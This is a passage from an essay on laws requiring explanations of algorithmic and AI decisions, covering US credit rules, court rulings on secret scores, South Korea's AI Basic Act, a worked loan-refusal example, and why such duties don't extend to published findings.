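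The two circulars may no longer reflect the Bureau's position. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025, and it can abandon guidance without the public procedure it must follow to change a regulation. But lenders would still have to give accurate reasons without the circulars, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation, which contain no exception for models that are hard to explain.

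### Two American courts and two secret scores

Outside credit cases, American courts have mostly had to rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Two well-known rulings applied it to secret scores and reached different results.

The Houston school district rated teachers partly by a statistical estimate of how much they had improved their pupils' test scores, and it wanted to dismiss most of those with poor ratings. A private company calculated the estimates and kept its method secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. Even a known error might go uncorrected, because fixing one teacher's data meant rerunning the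 analysis for the whole district, which could change other teachers' scores.

The court didn't order the company to reveal its method. It considered that if a public employer's use of a secret algorithm violates due process, the remedy is to end the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The French court similarly found that an authority can't base decisions solely on an algorithm it keeps secret. The teachers' case never reached trial because the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

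*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a proprietary score used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A Wisconsin judge mentioned Eric Loomis's high score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because its calculation was secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the answers and records used to produce the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score.

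The court required reports containing COMPAS scores to include warnings for judges about the tool, for example that its method is secret and that it bases its predictions on the behaviour of groups. It also held that the score must not determine the sentence. The warnings describe COMPAS in general, so a judge who reads them still won't know why a particular defendant scored high.

The different roles of the scores help reconcile the two rulings. In Houston, a teacher could lose her job because of the score itself, whereas the Wisconsin court accepted that Loomis's score was one consideration among several. But this distinction depends on the decision-maker's account of his own reasons. A judge may sincerely believe that a high score made no difference when it did, just as the people in the stocking experiment denied that position had influenced them. Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere,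 and the Houston ruling was a trial court's decision only that the teachers' claim could go to trial.

### South Korea's feasibility limit

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, a category that includes systems for assessing loan applications. Companies that offer such systems must prepare and carry out a plan to explain the result and the main criteria behind it, and to outline the data used to train the system. The Act also gives affected people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation.

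Both the duty and the right extend only as far as explanation is technically feasible. Developers of the most opaque systems may therefore have to explain the least, contrary to the EU court's view that complexity is no excuse. A company also has less reason to develop explainable models if failing to do so reduces its duties. Much will depend on whether officials judge feasibility by the model the company chose or by any model that could have done the job.

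The duties fall on companies that develop AI or provide services with it, so a bank that buys a scoring model for its own use could argue that it is only a user and so does not have to comply. The government can order a company to correct a violation and fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for ignoring the order, but has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### One refused loan

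Suppose Elena applies online for a loan from a bank that uses a scorecard anyone could read. The scorecard adds up points for three factors, and the bank approves applicants with at least 150 points.

| Factor | Elena's points | Average among applicants who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past repayments | 50 | 55 | 75 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 40 | 42 |
| Debts relative to income | 45 | 60 | 62 |
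| Total | 115 | 155 | 179 |

Elena is 35 points short. If she is in the United States, the bank must choose the principal reasons it gives her, and the commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of choosing them. The bank can compare her points on each factor with the average among applicants who just passed. She is 20 points below that average on time in her job, 15 on debts and 5 on repayments, so a bank giving two reasons would name time in her job and debts. The bank can instead use the average among all applicants. She is 25 points below that average on repayments, 22 on time in her job and 17 on debts, so the two reasons would be repayments and time in her job.

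Both letters would be lawful, although the scorecard and her application are the same in each case. The regulation doesn't require the bank to give her the scorecard with her points filled in, which would be a faithful causal account. The bank doesn't even have to tell her whether she has been in her job too briefly or too long.

If she lives in the EU and the decision is fully automated, the bank could tell her which data it used and what would have changed the result. Suppose that either five years in her job or having no other debts would have earned her 35 more points. The bank could truthfully write that she would have got the loan with five years in her job. This is useful if she plans to apply again, but paying off a credit card might have been easier.

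Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a neural network that has learned to score applications lower if they are sent late at night. Elena applied at two in the morning and was refused, but the network would have approved her at noon. It might also have approved her even at that hour if she had been in her job for five years. If so, the bank can list the time of her application among the data it used, tell her that five years in her job would have changed the result, and probably satisfy the EU court's test without telling her that applying at noon would have changed it too.

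The bank would violate Regulation B if the hour was a principal reason and the letter left it out. But the bank may not know that the hour was a principal reason. If the bank uses a feature attribution method to pick the reasons, the method can give the hour a score near zero even though the network depends on it. Elena would then receive a letter that looks the same as a lawful one, and neither she nor the bank would have reason to question it.

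In France, the 2018 ruling would help her only if a public body, such as a city fund for home repairs, had refused her. If the fund couldn't explain in detail how its network had handled her application, it would have to let an official decide. That official could still refuse her, for reasons she might find no easier to dispute. In South Korea, the bank or its supplier could give her the main criteria and claim that explaining the effect of the hour wasn't technically feasible.

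Elena can still use most of these answers. If the letter gives her time in her job as four months instead of four years, she can prove the mistake. These laws help people correct such mistakes fairly well because people know a great deal about their own lives. The laws are much worse at revealing what a model learned, which Elena cannot check.

### Whether organisations comply

Few researchers have tested what people receive when they ask for reasons. In *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), Dexe, Franke and colleagues had customers in five European countries use their GDPR rights to ask 26 insurers how they set premiums. The answers varied, and many had gaps. The study came before the EU court's ruling, so companies may answer more fully now. It also couldn't establish whether the answers matched the insurers' calculations, which is the problem CK faced.

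Violations of disclosure laws can be hard to find. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit of the tools and to notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. But the law applies only if the tool largely replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

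A rule requiring an explanation before publication would have the same weakness if it applied only to conclusions that an AI system had "substantially" produced, because usually only the publisher would know how much the system had contributed.

### Why these duties don't cover published findings

A bank's refusal affects the applicant even if she doesn't believe the bank's reasons, whereas a published finding has little effect until somebody accepts it. The publisher also owes no particular person an explanation, and that alone would make it hard for legislators to extend the existing duties from decisions to findings.

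The AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, "including their output" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A general-purpose model such as Claude wouldn't qualify just because a mathematician used it, but the Act doesn't require anyone to explain a theorem anyway.

Article 50 is the closest the EU AI Act comes to a rule on publication. Anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Article 50 does not require an explanation in either case.

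A stricter rule would conflict with the law on free expression, especially in the United States. Courts there are most hostile to prior restraint, which is government action that stops speech before it is published. In 1931 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that let judges shut down newspapers as public nuisances. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed publication would harm national security. A law that banned publishing a theorem until an official had approved the explanation would be much harder to defend, because a false theorem is much less dangerous.

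A court would probably treat Alpöge's posting of his Lean files as his speech, even though the theorem was written in code and no matter how much of that code Claude had written. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. By posting the files, Alpöge was communicating a mathematical claim to people who could read or run them.

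The law is less settled when no person has chosen or adopted the words. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. If other courts agreed, legislators would have more freedom to regulate what a system sends directly to its users. But they might gain little control over publication, since a person or company usually decides to release a finding. Readers also have a right to receive speech, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that burdened this right by requiring people to ask the post office to deliver foreign political propaganda mailed to them.

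European law is less absolute. The European Court of Human Rights allows some restraints before publication but examines them with particular care. A government would have to show that it needed the explanation requirement to prevent a serious harm, and that a milder measure such as a warning would not be enough. A government might be able to show this for claims about the safety of a drug, but it is hard to imagine one doing so for claims about the distribution of prime numbers.

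Governments have more freedom when a finding is part of a sale or a professional service. American advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the Commission, independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general text. The reasonable-basis rule doesn't require advertisers to explain how their products work or to get anyone's approval before making a claim.

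The crack report is closer to this kind of case than to a theorem. A road authority could require an explanation in its contract with the firm, without a new law. Legislators could require a licensed engineer to sign such reports. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld North Carolina's requirement that a drone company have a surveyor's licence before selling certain maps made from its photographs, despite the company's objection that this restricted its speech. Courts don't all treat such licences alike, but they are much more likely to uphold a rule for paid inspections than one for everybody who publishes a finding.

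### Liability after publication

The usual alternative to approving a statement in advance is to make the publisher pay if the statement turns out to be false and causes harm. True conclusions can then be published without an explanation. But someone has to be harmed first, and then has to persuade a court that the publisher was responsible.

American courts have often protected publishers from such claims. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's contents. Courts had held makers of aeronautical charts liable, but the appeals court distinguished those charts from the book because they are technical tools that pilots use directly. By that reasoning, a crack report that an authority uses to schedule maintenance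 looks more like a chart, while a theorem in a journal looks more like the book.

Claims over false statements by language models also seem hard to win, judging by the first cases. A journalist using ChatGPT got the false answer that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in 2025. The journalist had quickly realised that the statement was false, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had suffered no financial loss. Such a claim would be stronger if a reader had believed the statement and passed it on.

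In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect that is at least likely if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove. A company that can't explain its system would then have trouble disproving the defect, which gives companies a financial reason to keep their systems explainable. But the directive doesn't treat information itself as a product, so somebody who lost money because of a false scientific claim could not rely on it.

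Liability also gives publishers a reason to check conclusions in whatever way works best. If the firm misses a crack and a court asks whether it was careful, records of ultrasonic tests would probably help it more than a paragraph the model wrote about rust. If a theorem is false, there may be nobody to sue and no loss to measure. Mathematicians might waste years building on it, but courts don't normally compensate people for that.
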